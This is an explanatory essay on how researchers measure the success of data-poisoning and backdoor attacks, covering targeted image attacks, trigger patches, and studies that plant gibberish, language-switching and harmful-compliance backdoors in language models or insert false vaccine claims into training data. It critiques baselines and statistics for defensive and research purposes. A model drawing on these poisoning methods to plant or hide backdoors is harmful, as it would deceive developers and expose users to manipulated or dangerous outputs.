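Barash and colleagues describe the changes in accuracy as negligible in all their experiments, but the main text gives neither the measured changes nor a value for α. Their success rate counts only misclassified targets, so a trial in which accuracy fell by ten points would still count as a success if its target was misclassified, although it would not meet their own definition for any sensible α.

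Their theorem gives some reason to expect small changes. It considers a region around the target and an attacker who removes every example there that has the target's true class. With high probability, the error afterwards is at most

lowest achievable error + learning tolerance + share of inputs removed

where the learning tolerance is how far the learner may fall short of the best available model. A clean learner can't beat the lowest achievable error, so the attack costs at most the other two terms. If the tolerance is 1% and the removed examples represent 1% of all inputs, accuracy falls by no more than two points. The theorem says less about the target. It guarantees that the learner gives the attacker's label to a certain share of inputs in the region, which may or may not include the target itself.

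Showing that accuracy hasn't changed takes a lot of test data. With 200 test examples for each model and accuracy around 90%, the 95% interval for the difference is about ±5.9 points, so finding no significant change doesn't rule out a five-point loss. To show that the change is below an α of two points, the whole interval has to lie between −2 and +2. Even if the two measured accuracies are identical, that takes about 1,730 examples for each model, or fewer if both models are tested on the same examples. A small test set therefore helps an attacker appear to meet the second condition, because a real loss of accuracy can go undetected.

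### The baseline for a single example

A trained model is either right or wrong on a single example, so a useful baseline is how often the learner would give the target the attacker's label if it were retrained many times on untouched data. If that happens in 30% of clean runs and 40% of attacked runs, the attack has raised the chance by ten percentage points, although a paper could report a success rate of 40%.

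For an omission attack, the comparison runs can use all 400 examples or, as with overall accuracy, a set with 20 deleted at random.

Many experimenters instead choose a target that the model classifies correctly before the attack, as Barash and colleagues did with digits and film reviews. This excludes targets the model always gets wrong, but can still include ones it sometimes gets wrong. Suppose a network always gets 80% of examples right and gets the other 20% right half the time, so its accuracy is 90%. Among the examples it classifies correctly in one run, one in nine comes from that unreliable 20%. A cleanly retrained network will misclassify half of those, so a null attack succeeds about 5.6% of the time. That hardly matters if the reported success rate is 0.87, but it could account for much of a rate of 0.10.

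Skipping the check can matter more. In *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) paired 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with each of the nine wrong labels. For one analysis they removed 1,135 of the 9,000 pairs (12.6%) because a clean model already gave the image the attacker's label. A single clean model gives each image one label, so it could exclude at most 1,000 pairs. They must therefore have used several clean models, which sometimes disagreed.

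### A comparison with a benchmark

The baseline affects Barash and colleagues' main comparison with other attacks. They attacked three networks on CIFAR-10 without knowing which network the learner used, and chose the deletions using a different one. The success rates were 0.14 for VGG11, 0.15 for MobileNetV2 and 0.25 for ResNet-18. They compared the average for VGG11 and MobileNetV2, 0.145, with 0.085 for the same two networks in *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, and concluded that omission works better.

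The benchmark figure is for a single attack, Bullseye Polytope, and comes from 100 trials per network, which gives a standard error of about 2 points. The main text of the omission paper doesn't give the number of CIFAR-10 trials. If it was also 100 per network, the difference of 6 points is about 1.9 standard errors, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

The two attackers also had different powers. In the benchmark, the attacker made faint changes to 25 of 2,500 training images. Barash and colleagues allowed deletions up to the square root of the dataset's size, or 50 images in a dataset of 2,500. It isn't obvious how many faint changes are equivalent to one deletion.

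More seriously, the two papers may define success differently. The benchmark counts a success only when the network gives the target the attacker's chosen label. Barash and colleagues define their success rate as the share of trials in which the learner misclassifies the target, which could include any wrong label. They describe the CIFAR-10 target as a randomly selected image and don't mention checking that the network classified it correctly before the attack.

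In the benchmark, clean versions of these two networks misclassified 25.1% and 20.5% of test images. If Barash and colleagues' networks were about as accurate, and they counted any wrong label on unchecked targets, a null attack would score about 0.23, well above the 0.145 they report. If they counted only the chosen label, and mistakes were spread evenly across the nine wrong classes, a null attack would score about 0.025, and 0.145 would be a real effect. The second reading is more likely, since it would be strange for an attack to make errors on its target less likely, but a reader can't confirm it without a clean control.

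*Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* also shows how much success rates depend on the experimental set-up. It reproduces earlier attacks in roughly their original settings, then changes one aspect at a time. The table gives the results, from 100 trials each, for feature collision (the *Poison Frogs!* attack) and for convex polytope, a later attack with the same aim.

| Set-up | Feature collision | Convex polytope |
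|---|---|---|
| Close to the original paper | 92% | 88% |
| Standard training methods | 51% | 12% |
| ResNet-18 as the learner's network | 4% | 88% (already used) |
| Smaller changes to the poisoned images | 7% | 80% |
| Network pre-trained on different data | 16% | 100% |
| Network unknown to the attacker | 4% | 16% |
| Target image flipped left to right | 7% | 40% |

"Standard training methods" means a common optimiser with random crops and flips of the training images, which most practitioners use anyway. The last row shows how narrow a single target can be. An attack on one photograph of a car may fail on another photograph of the same car. Likewise, the contractor's attack might fail if the rival rewrote the bid before sending it.

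Which attack ranks as stronger can depend on the size of the training set. With 1% of the data poisoned and a training set of 500 images, convex polytope succeeded 100% of the time and feature collision 46%. With 50,000 images and the same share poisoned, convex polytope's success rate fell to 26% and feature collision's rose to 78%.

### Easy targets and hard ones

Even in a fixed set-up, an attack may work far better on some targets than on others. Xu and colleagues took 100 test photographs of planes and tried to make a network give each one each of the nine wrong labels, training eight times per attempt. The average success rate was 78.9%. The attack worked all eight times for 58.7% of the 900 photo-label combinations, but less than 40% of the time for 17.4% of them.

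They argue that averages over random targets are misleading because "security guarantees are inherently worst-case", and that researchers should report success on the hardest targets. To find these without running an attack, they train 100 clean networks for 40 passes over the data each, and score every test image by how often its prediction is correct after each pass. Images that clean networks get right early and reliably should be hard to poison. For planes, attacks succeeded 47.3% of the time on the 50 highest-scoring images and 93.8% on the 50 lowest-scoring ones.

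Clean networks often misclassify the low-scoring images anyway, which might explain part of this gap, but far from all of it. A network gives an image only one wrong label, so a null attack can succeed for at most one of the nine wrong labels, an average of 11%.

Choosing hard targets from clean training also has a statistical advantage. If a researcher instead picked the targets on which the attack had just done worst, some would be included only because of bad luck in eight runs. Even eight successes in eight runs are compatible with a true success rate as low as about 68%.

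But the score is a rough guide. On 200 randomly chosen images from one class, its correlation with success was only −0.14 for the main attack, gradient matching, and −0.51 for Bullseye Polytope. On TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes, the pattern sometimes reversed. In one test, gradient matching succeeded on 66% of attempts against the supposedly hard targets and 25% against the easy ones. Xu and colleagues attribute this to networks that had learned too little from 500 images per class.

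The phrase "worst-case" is also a problem, because the hardest targets are the worst case for the attacker, not the defender. For a defender, the worst case is the user whose message is easiest to misclassify, and a success rate measured on the hardest targets would make the system look safer than it is for that user. Xu and colleagues do advise defenders to prioritize the most vulnerable examples, but their argument about security guarantees supports testing easy targets at least as much as hard ones.

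Each way of choosing targets answers a different question:

- Random targets show how likely the attack is to work on a typical test input.
- The hardest targets show whether an attacker can rely on the method whatever the target turns out to be. The contractor, who has one particular bid in mind, would want to know this before paying for an attack.
- The easiest targets show what an attacker can do who is free to choose, such as a spammer who needs any one of 1,000 advertisements to get through.

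Success also depends on which wrong label the attacker chooses. For ships, average success ranged from 67% for the hardest label to 93% for the easiest. An attacker who would accept any mistake can pick the easiest label, so a rate averaged over all nine wrong labels understates that attacker's chances.

An average also can't show whether an attack causes misclassification consistently. Suppose one attack succeeds on the same half of its targets in every run, while another has an independent 50% chance of succeeding on each target in each run. Both have an average success rate of 50%. If "consistently" means eight runs out of eight, the first attack succeeds on half its targets and the second on about 0.4% of them. Reporting the rate for each target, as Xu and colleagues do in a histogram, shows the difference.

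### What a recent defence counts as success

Defence papers also have to define attack success, because they measure a defence by whether attacks fail. In *SAGE*, Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026) propose finding poisoned images by comparing the training data with a few examples that an expert has verified as clean or poisoned. For attacks on a single target, they define the attack success rate as the share of 20 trials in which the network gives the target the attacker's chosen label.

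The paper on the defence SAGE describes an attacker who wants overall accuracy to remain largely unaffected, but the attack's success rate doesn't include that condition. Instead, the paper applies it to the defence, which should stop the attack, keep accuracy close to what clean data would give and discard little data. Against one version of gradient matching, SAGE and an older defence called EPIC both reduced the success rate to 5%, but SAGE discarded about 900 of the 50,000 images and EPIC about 20,000.

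Han and colleagues want accuracy close to that of a network trained on the original clean data, but they compare SAGE with undefended networks trained on the poisoned data. SAGE lost between 0.3 and 5.1 points of accuracy on CIFAR-10 in that comparison. If the poison itself had lowered accuracy, the loss relative to a network trained on clean data would be larger.

Twenty trials are enough to detect the largest effects. On CIFAR-10, Bullseye Polytope succeeded in 95% to 100% of trials without a defence and in none with SAGE, although zero successes in 20 trials gives a 95% confidence interval that extends up to 16%. The smaller effects are much less certain. In one setting, SAGE reduced feature collision from three successes to none. If both results come from the same 20 poisoned datasets, only three trials changed outcome, and all three would change in the same direction 25% of the time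 if SAGE had no effect, so this could easily be chance. On TinyImageNet, Bullseye Polytope fell from six successes to two. Even if both remaining successes were among the original six, the same calculation gives a probability of 12.5%.

Han and colleagues don't report how often a network trained on clean data gives the target the attacker's label. After SAGE had removed the suspected gradient-matching poison, the networks were about 90% accurate. If their mistakes are spread evenly across the nine wrong classes, an ordinary test image gets the attacker's label about 1.1% of the time without any poison. Over 20 trials, that gives about a one in five chance of at least one apparent success. The 5% success rate that remained after SAGE is one success in 20 trials, so it may be an ordinary mistake that no defence against poisoning could have prevented.

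## Hidden triggers in image classifiers and language models

A trigger is meant to work on any input the attacker adds it to, not just a single target example, so researchers can test a backdoor on thousands of inputs instead of 20 or 50. That removes much of the sampling error, but they still need to compare the results with those of a clean model, which also gives some triggered inputs the label the attacker wants.

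Esfandiari and colleagues define success by comparing how plausible the attacker's label is given the clean training data with how plausible it is given the poisoned data.

### Measuring how odd a label is

One example is an attacker who wants an image classifier to label military jets as airliners whenever a small magenta square appears in the picture. The attacker adds the square to some of the training images and changes those images' labels to "airliner".

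Esfandiari and colleagues use conformal p-values to measure how plausible the label "airliner" is for a new picture. The learner scores how odd a label is for a picture. The score might be high, for instance, when the model gives that label a low probability. Suppose the learner has scored 99 earlier pictures with their true labels. It then scores the new picture with the label "airliner" and counts how many of the 100 pictures, including the new one, have a score at least as high as the new picture's. If 3 of the earlier pictures do, the count is 4 and the p-value is 4/100, or 0.04.

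A low p-value means that the label would fit the picture unusually badly. Each label gets its own p-value, and the p-values needn't add up to 1. The labels with p-values above some level ε form the prediction set. If the pictures are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely, this set contains the true label at least 1 − ε of the time.

The definitions apply to one triggered input at a time, here a picture of a jet with the square added:

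- An attack is non-trivial if, given the clean data, the attacker's label has a lower p-value than the true label.
- It is weakly effective if, given the poisoned data, the attacker's label has a higher p-value than the true label.
- It is empirically (1 − r)-effective if the attacker's label has a p-value below both r and the true label's p-value given the clean data, and is the only label with a p-value above r given the poisoned data.

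The p-values in this example are invented. Both pictures show a jet with the magenta square, but one is sharp and the other is blurred.

| Label | Sharp picture, clean data | Sharp picture, poisoned data | Blurred picture, clean data | Blurred picture, poisoned data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military jet | 0.70 | 0.03 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| Airliner | 0.04 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Helicopter | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

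The attack is non-trivial and weakly effective on both pictures, since "airliner" moves from second place to first. On the sharp picture it is also 95%-effective, because r = 0.05 meets every condition. Given the clean data, the p-value of "airliner" is 0.04, below 0.05. Given the poisoned data, it is 0.60, and the p-values of both other labels are below 0.05.

No value of r works for the blurred picture, because the condition on the clean data requires r to be above 0.40 and the condition on the poisoned data requires it to be below 0.30. The plausibility of "airliner", the attacker's label, fell from 0.40 to 0.30, and it comes first only because "military jet" has become much less plausible. Esfandiari and colleagues added the stricter definition to exclude cases like this. The attacker may not care about the distinction, since "airliner" is the most plausible label either way.

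All these definitions depend on the choice of score, as the paper warns, so an attack can be effective under one score and ineffective under another. They also assume that the attacker wants the model to produce the label written on the poisoned examples. If the attacker wrote "airliner" to make the model produce some other label, the attack would wrongly count as ineffective under these definitions. Esfandiari and colleagues leave that case to future work.

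### What the detection theorem proves

An attack that succeeds under the strict definition is detectable. For the sharp picture, the prediction set at level 0.05 is {military jet} with the clean data and {airliner} with the poisoned data. Two untampered datasets should rarely produce sets with no label in common, because each set contains the true label at least 95% of the time.

Esfandiari and colleagues put the chance that prediction sets from two independent, untampered datasets fail to overlap at no more than 1 − (1 − ε)², which is 9.75% when ε is 0.05. Their main theorem states that if the clean data are exchangeable and the attack is effective, the clean and poisoned prediction sets fail to overlap more often than this bound allows. The theorem places no limit on the attacker's computing power, and the overlap test runs in polynomial time. But the defender needs data known to be clean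 and has to run the test on inputs that contain the trigger.

The proof of the 9.75% figure wrongly assumes that the two datasets, each taken together with the same test picture, are independent. They are dependent because they share a randomly drawn picture and because the poisoned dataset reuses most of the clean one. Without this assumption, the bound rises only slightly, to 10% at ε = 0.05. Each set omits the true label with probability at most ε, so the probability that at least one of them does is at most 2ε, however the datasets are related.

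More importantly, the theorem covers only attacks that are effective in the strict sense. The attack on the blurred picture changes the most plausible label but isn't effective in that sense, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that a defender can detect it. The theorem also doesn't specify the share of inputs on which an attack must be effective. An attack that is effective on 5% of triggered pictures might make the prediction sets disagree on only 5% of them, which is within the 10% disagreement that untampered datasets could produce.

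The experiments point to the same gap. Esfandiari and colleagues tested 500 triggered and 500 clean CIFAR-10 images that were not used in training. With 0.1% of the training data poisoned and ε at 0.05, their test missed 2.4% of the triggered images and wrongly flagged 0.8% of the clean ones. With 0.002% poisoned, it flagged 52% of the triggered images, while the attack's reported success rate was 68.95%. About 10% of images would have received the attacker's label without any poison, so the poison accounts for about 59%. At least about 7% of the triggered images therefore received the label because of the poison and went undetected.

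The detection rate also needs a baseline. When nobody had poisoned the training data, the test still flagged 9.8% of the triggered CIFAR-10 images. The paper describes these as correctly identified, but the two datasets it compared were identical.

### Success without any poison

Esfandiari and colleagues trained networks at several poison rates on CIFAR-10 and on GTSRB, a collection of German road-sign photographs. They measured accuracy on ordinary test images and the attack success rate on the same images with a small patch added as the trigger. The corrected columns are calculated from their figures.

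| Poisoned share | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 success | Corrected | GTSRB accuracy | GTSRB success | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 93.35% | 10.0% | 0% | 97.43% | 1.02% | 0% |
| 0.002% | 93.57% | 68.95% | 65.5% | 97.65% | 1.54% | 0.5% |
| 0.01% | 93.35% | 97.57% | 97.3% | 96.79% | 87.77% | 87.6% |
| 0.1% | 94.08% | 99.81% | 99.8% | 97.78% | 99.57% | 99.6% |
| 0.2% | 94.01% | 100% | 100% | 97.34% | 99.44% | 99.4% |
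| 1% | 93.28% | 100% | 100% | 97.92% | 99.98% | 100.0% |

Esfandiari and colleagues count an attack as successful whenever the classifier assigns a test image to the attacker's chosen class, even if the image belongs to that class. By this measure, the attack appears to succeed on 10.0% of CIFAR-10 images with no poison, because CIFAR-10 has ten equally common classes and a good classifier correctly assigns a tenth of the test images to the chosen one. They say the measure "grossly over approximates the success rate", and that they use it because it seems to be the most common in the literature.

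The baseline is easy to remove. Let s be the reported success rate and s₀ the rate with no poison. Suppose that every input with the attacker's label before the attack keeps it, and that the attack converts a share c of the rest. Then

s = s₀ + (1 − s₀) × c

and solving for c gives the corrected rate:

c = (s − s₀) / (1 − s₀)

For the attack with a reported success rate of 68.95%, the corrected rate is (0.6895 − 0.10) / 0.90, or 65.5%. The correction is small because there are ten classes and the attack is strong. It would be much larger for a spam filter with two classes. If half the test messages are legitimate and the attacker wants every triggered message classified as legitimate, a trigger that has no effect on a perfect filter still has a success rate of 50%. A reported rate of 60% would then be corrected to 20%.

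Some researchers leave out images that already belong to the attacker's class when they calculate the success rate. *Diversity Matters* (2026), which studies how an attacker should choose which images to poison, defines the rate this way. Leaving these images out gives the same answer as measuring s₀ if a clean model gives the attacker's label to exactly these images and the attack doesn't change their labels. But a clean model also mistakenly gives that label to some images from other classes. Measuring s₀ accounts for these mistakes, while leaving out one class doesn't.

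The experimenter has to measure s₀ by running the clean model on inputs that contain the trigger. A patch might cover part of a road sign and make even a clean model misread it. An experimenter who measured s₀ on unaltered pictures would wrongly attribute that error to the poisoning rather than to the patch.

The poison rates in the table may understate how many different images were poisoned, because Esfandiari and colleagues chose the poisoned images afresh on each of the 200 passes through the data. A rate of 0.002% is one of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, but the network may have seen up to 200 different images with the patch. An attacker who altered one image in a fixed dataset could not arrange that, so the 68.95% success rate at this poison rate doesn't show that one altered image would work as well.

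### Two significant changes that mislead

At a poison rate of 0.1%, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 94.08%, up from 93.35%. On 10,000 test images, the standard error of the difference is 0.34 points, so the rise is about 2.1 standard errors. Under the two-sided rule with a tolerance of 1.96 standard errors, the attack succeeds.

The trigger worked on 99.81% of images, so the attack did succeed, but the rise in accuracy is barely related to that success. At a poison rate of 0.01%, the trigger worked on 97.57% of images, but the rule counts that attack as a failure because accuracy was 93.35%, exactly the same as without poison. The one-sided rule counts both attacks as failures. Accuracy on ordinary images can't measure whether this attack succeeded, because the attacker wants the model's output to change only when the trigger is present.

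The rise may also be noise. It is the largest of five changes, and after a Bonferroni correction for all five it would have to reach 2.58 standard errors to be significant. Accuracy also does not rise steadily with the amount of poison, since at 1% it was slightly below the clean figure. The six CIFAR-10 accuracies have a standard deviation of 0.35 points. If that is ordinary variation between training runs, two runs will often differ by 0.5 points or more.

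Other set-ups vary less. *Diversity Matters* reports an accuracy of 94.38% ± 0.13 for unattacked networks on CIFAR-10, so a rise of 0.73 points would stand out. The same rise would not stand out on Imagenette, a set of larger photographs, where the paper reports 82.03% ± 0.98.

On GTSRB, the success rate itself is misleading. At the lowest poison rate, it rose from 1.02% to 1.54%, a rise of about 3.7 standard errors on the standard test set of 12,630 images. The rise would have been significant at the 5% level even with only 3,600 images. A researcher could truthfully report that poisoning a tiny share of the data raised the success rate by half, a statistically significant increase.

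In practice, the trigger hardly works. The patch changes the classification of about five more signs per thousand with the poison than without it, and an attacker who puts it on a single road sign will fail about 98% of the time either way. The significance test shows that the two networks respond differently to the patch, but with only one run of each, it doesn't show that the poison caused the difference.

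Whether half a percentage point matters depends on how often the attacker can use the trigger. If a spammer's trigger phrase had the same effect on a mail filter, an extra 5,200 of every million messages would get through, which the spammer might consider a success. Evaluators should set the required success rate in advance, based on what the attacker needs.

For most of the attacks in the table, the choice of threshold hardly matters. On GTSRB, the corrected rate jumps from 0.5% to 87.6% as the poison rate rises from 0.002% to 0.01%, so any threshold between those two corrected rates counts the first attack as a failure and the second as a success. Esfandiari and colleagues compare the jump to a phase transition. The exception is the attack on CIFAR-10 at a poison rate of 0.002%, which has a 65.5% success rate. An attacker with only one chance might reject that rate, while one who could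 try repeatedly would probably accept it.

### Two hundred and fifty documents

A language model produces text instead of choosing from a list of labels, so researchers first have to decide what behaviour counts as success. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) aimed to make models write gibberish after a trigger phrase and normal text otherwise, which is easy to recognise.

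They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, each on about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) per parameter. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double that amount. For each combination of model size and amount of text, they used 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents and repeated each setup with three random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

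To measure success, Souly and colleagues had each model continue 300 pieces of text, with and without the trigger at the end. They call the continuations without the trigger controls. They then compared the perplexity of the two sets. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is. If p₁ to pₙ are the probabilities of its n tokens, each given the text before it, then

perplexity = exp( −(ln p₁ + … + ln pₙ) / n )

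A text has a perplexity of 10 if a language model assigns each token a probability of 1/10. Gibberish has a high perplexity because each token is hard to predict from the ones before it.

An attack counted as successful if the trigger raised average perplexity by more than 50, the point at which the text was judged to become noticeably worse. With 250 or 500 poisoned documents, the rise was above 200 at the end of training for every model size. With 100 documents, the attack failed. The threshold is a matter of judgment, but raising it to 100 or 150 would not change the result for models trained on 250 or more poisoned documents.

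The controls come from the same poisoned model without the trigger, so on their own they can't show whether the trigger phrase would also confuse an unpoisoned model. The failures with 100 poisoned documents suggest that it wouldn't, because if it did, it should have confused the models trained on those documents too.

Average perplexity doesn't reveal how often the trigger worked. A mean rise of 200 could come from a rise of 200 on every prompt, or from a rise of 800 on one prompt in four and none on the others. An attacker who wanted to disable a service would prefer the first, while one who wanted occasional disruption might accept the second. A success rate, the share of prompts on which the model wrote gibberish, would distinguish the two cases.

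### A number or a percentage

The attack worked about equally well on both models, although 250 documents were 0.0035% of the training tokens for the 600-million-parameter model and only 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter model, a roughly 22-fold difference. Souly and colleagues conclude that researchers should measure the strength of a poisoning attack by the number of poisoned examples, not their percentage. If they are right, a bigger training set gives an attacker more places to insert poison without requiring much more of it.

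They found a similar pattern when they fine-tuned existing models, which means training them further on a smaller dataset. One backdoor made GPT-3.5-turbo, an older OpenAI model, answer in German when the trigger appeared. It took between 50 and 90 poisoned examples to reach a success rate above 80%, whether the dataset contained 1,000 examples or 100,000. They also fitted a curve to these results, in which n is the size of the dataset and β the number of poisoned examples:

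success rate = (2/n)^(0.9^β)

According to the curve, an 80% success rate requires about 32 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 and about 37 in a dataset of 100,000. Both numbers are lower than the 50 to 90 that Souly and colleagues observed, probably because the published value of 0.9 is rounded. A value of 0.949, for example, would give about 64 and 74. Either way, a dataset 100 times as large needs roughly 16% to 17% more poisoned examples. They caution that many other curves would fit their data about as well.

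The number of poisoned examples required also depends on the learner's settings. With 1,000 examples, changing the learning rate, which controls how strongly each example affects the model, raised the number needed for 80% success from 20 to 90. Increasing the dataset a hundredfold had a far smaller effect. A claim such as "250 documents are enough" therefore applies only to a particular behaviour, training procedure and success threshold.

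*Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* found that an attack's success against image classifiers depends on the size of the training set as well as on the percentage of it that is poisoned, so that percentage was already a doubtful measure for these models.

### What a backdoored model should still do

The attacker in Souly and colleagues' experiments wants the backdoor to stay hidden, so a high attack success rate is not enough. A model that switched to German after any odd phrase would have a perfect success rate, but users would soon notice. For several of their backdoors, Souly and colleagues also report clean accuracy, the share of prompts without a trigger on which the model behaves normally, and near-trigger accuracy, the same share for prompts containing a phrase that resembles the trigger.

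In one experiment, the backdoor made Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, comply with harmful requests. A model fine-tuned on 1,000 examples, 100 of them poisoned, complied with 96% of harmful requests that contained the trigger. It refused all harmful requests without a trigger, but complied with 7% of those that contained a similar phrase, which the attacker didn't want. The success rate without poison should be close to zero, because Souly and colleagues kept only questions that the original model refused.

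"Clean accuracy" means something different in this paper than in work on image classifiers. Esfandiari and colleagues measure how many clean images the network labels correctly. In the language-switching experiment, clean accuracy is the share of ordinary questions the model answers in English, so a model that answered them all wrongly, but in English, would score 100%.

Souly and colleagues therefore also ran standard tests of knowledge and reasoning. On eight tests, a backdoored version of Pythia, a 6.9-billion-parameter open model, scored within one percentage point of the original. The largest change was a fall from 23.0% to 22.0% on LogiQA, a test of logical reasoning. The unpoisoned model's originally reported LogiQA score was 21.5%, so repeating the test without any attack changed the score by 1.5 points, more than the poison did.

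The same comparison for Llama came out very differently. Each figure below comes from 100 questions.

| Measure | Original model | Fine-tuned without poison | Fine-tuned with poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct on ARC-Easy (school science) | 95% | 50% | 75% |
| Correct on ARC-Challenge (harder science) | 84% | 41% | 54% |
| Correct on PIQA (everyday physics) | 76% | 58% | 69% |
| Harmless XSTest questions refused | 6% | 29% | 39% |

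The attacker in this experiment tampers with the fine-tuning data, and the learner would have fine-tuned the model anyway, so the right baseline is the model fine-tuned without poison. The poisoned model scored 25 points higher than that baseline on ARC-Easy, so by this standard the attack didn't damage the model's abilities. Its score was 20 points lower than the original model's, so a comparison with the original would wrongly suggest damage.

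The gain on ARC-Easy is about 3.8 standard errors, while the other three differences are all below two. The poison probably didn't teach the model any science. The fine-tuning examples had free-form answers, and Souly and colleagues attribute part of the drop in scores to models no longer answering multiple-choice questions with a letter. They suspect that the poisoned dataset did less harm because it was more varied. If so, the gain depends on which examples replaced the poison in the control.

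### Backdoors that later training removes

After a language model's initial training, developers usually train it further to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests before releasing it. A backdoor that works before this stage may not work afterwards.

Souly and colleagues further trained their models with language-switching backdoors on German questions with English answers, as a stand-in for safety training. About 100 such examples reduced the backdoor's success rate on GPT-3.5-turbo to below 30%, and similar training reduced it almost to zero on Pythia. Further training on ordinary text also weakened the backdoor in Pythia, but more slowly. Three versions that all started near 100% lost their backdoors at different speeds, so the success rate straight after poisoning did not predict how long the backdoor would last.

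The main experiment, with 250 documents, measured success at the end of pretraining and did not test whether the gibberish backdoor would survive later training. Souly and colleagues say they have not demonstrated an attack that works from start to finish, and they describe earlier evidence on whether backdoors persist as inconclusive. In one earlier study, backdoors that produce gibberish survived later training, while those that unlock harmful answers mostly did not. Another study found that backdoors were more likely to survive in larger models, though its researchers had planted them after pretraining.

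An attacker who wants to disrupt a finished product needs the backdoor to work in the version people use. A success rate measured before safety training is at best a prediction of whether it will. That rate is more directly relevant if someone releases the model without further training.

### False medical information

Some attackers would not need a trigger. AHRQ PSNet's *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), a summary on a US health agency's patient-safety site, describes an experiment in which Alber, Yang and colleagues planted false medical information in a popular training dataset. The attack succeeds if the model gives harmful answers to ordinary medical questions.

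According to a passage quoted in Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*, the researchers replaced one million of 100 billion training tokens, or 0.001%, with false claims about vaccines. The replacement required 2,000 articles, which cost five dollars to generate, and "led to a 4.8 percent increase in harmful content". Kowatek's *It’s remarkably easy to inject new medical misinformation into LLMs*, a repost of an Ars Technica news report, says that over 7% of answers were harmful at the same poison rate and over 10% were harmful at 0.01%.

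These figures are hard to interpret without the rate for an unpoisoned model. Suppose they describe the same model and 7% of its answers were harmful. If the increase was 4.8 percentage points, a clean model would have given harmful answers about 2.2% of the time, and the corrected success rate would be 4.9%. If the increase was 4.8% in relative terms, the clean rate would have been about 6.7% and the corrected rate only 0.3%. The figures might also come from different models, in which case neither calculation applies.

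The count of harmful answers also depends on the graders. A program can recognise German, but deciding whether medical advice is harmful takes judgment, and graders who know which model was poisoned may judge its answers more severely. For a fair comparison, the same graders must assess both models' answers without knowing which model produced each one.

NYU Langone, the medical centre where members of the team work, reports that common benchmarks failed to detect the corrupted models. Kowatek says that these models and the control models had comparable scores on five medical benchmarks. A developer who relied on these scores would have concluded that nothing was wrong, even though the model was giving users more harmful answers.

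In a passage that Kowatek quotes, the researchers also estimated that attacking a larger model, trained on 2 trillion tokens, would take 40,000 articles. That is 20 times as many articles for 20 times as much text, so the estimate assumes that the attacker has to poison a constant percentage of the training text. If the finding of Souly and colleagues applied here, something close to the original 2,000 articles might be enough.

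There is good reason to doubt that the results of Souly and colleagues extend to false claims about vaccines. Their trigger phrases hardly ever occur in ordinary text, so nothing in the clean data contradicts what the model learns about them. Vaccines, however, are a common subject, so a larger training set contains more accurate text to compete with the false articles. Researchers could settle which estimate is closer by planting the same false claims in training sets of several sizes and grading the answers of both clean and poisoned models.

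## An attacker trained by reinforcement learning

Someone who trains an attacker by reinforcement learning has to define success as a number beforehand, whereas graders can decide what counts as a harmful answer after the model has produced it. In reinforcement learning, a program (the agent) tries actions and receives a numerical reward for the results. At first it chooses more or less at random, but the learning rule makes it more likely to repeat actions that led to a high reward in similar circumstances. Over many attempts the agent settles on a policy, a way of choosing actions that earns a high total reward. The reward is the agent's only information about what its designer wants, so if the reward differs from the designer's idea of a successful attack, the agent learns to pursue the reward.

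### Choosing which graphs to spoil

Dineen, Haque and Bielskas (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning For Data Poisoning on Graph Neural Networks*, trained an agent to tamper with graphs, which are sets of points, or nodes, joined by lines. The learner is a neural network that sorts graphs into eight types, such as circles and cubes. Chemists also represent molecules as graphs, and the paper's hypothetical attacker sends bad examples to a crowdsourced research project.

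The experiment used 150 training graphs and 30 test graphs. The network first trained on clean data for 70 epochs, or passes over the training set. In each episode the agent then made ten picks from the training graphs, and each pick added a random cluster of ten nodes to the chosen graph. After every pick the network trained for one more epoch, and the agent received

reward = clean test accuracy − test accuracy after retraining

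Dineen and colleagues ran 175 episodes and repeated the experiment ten times. They use the relative reward, Q − Q_A, which is harmless here because the agent cannot influence Q. They count an attack as successful when the reward is positive, which amounts to a one-sided test with a tolerance of zero.

The paper describes the agent's improvement over picking graphs at random as modest. Tampering sometimes raised accuracy instead of lowering it, but this was rare when the agent picked the graphs, and the increases were smaller than with random picks.

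Dineen and colleagues then made the graphs about ten times larger, with 1,500 to 2,000 nodes. Clean accuracy went up and rewards dropped sharply, although the agent still did somewhat better than chance. They infer that larger graphs make the network more robust. But the added cluster still had only ten nodes, less than 1% of a large graph, so the attack may simply have been weaker.

### One changed prediction

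With 30 test graphs, one extra mistake lowers accuracy by 1/30, or about 3.3 percentage points, which is enough for the attack to count as a success.

If the agent made its picks but the graphs were left unchanged, a few predictions would probably still change because the network trains for an extra epoch. If each change is equally likely to be for better or worse, the chance of a positive reward is 50% when one test graph changes between right and wrong, 25% when two do, 50% when three do and 31% when four do. Such a null attack therefore succeeds between a quarter and half of the time if it changes any results, and an episode gives it ten chances. A fall in accuracy is significant at the 5% level in a one-sided paired test only if the network gets at least five more graphs wrong, a drop of 16.7 percentage points.

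The extra training may also consistently raise or lower accuracy. By the end of an episode, the attacked network has trained for up to ten more epochs than the clean one. If it was still improving after 70 epochs, the extra training hides some of the damage. If it had begun to memorise its training graphs, accuracy might fall even without tampering. The proper baseline is a network trained for the same number of extra epochs on untouched graphs.

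Picking graphs at random is a useful control, but it doesn't supply this baseline because it also spoils ten graphs. The agent's network and the random picker's network both get the extra epochs, so comparing them is fair and supports the claim that the agent chooses somewhat better than chance. Only a null attack can show whether a positive reward means that tampering did any harm.

### The luckiest of 175 episodes

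Dineen and colleagues report averages over their ten runs. An attacker using such an agent would more likely keep the tampered dataset from the best episode, and a researcher might be tempted to report that episode instead.

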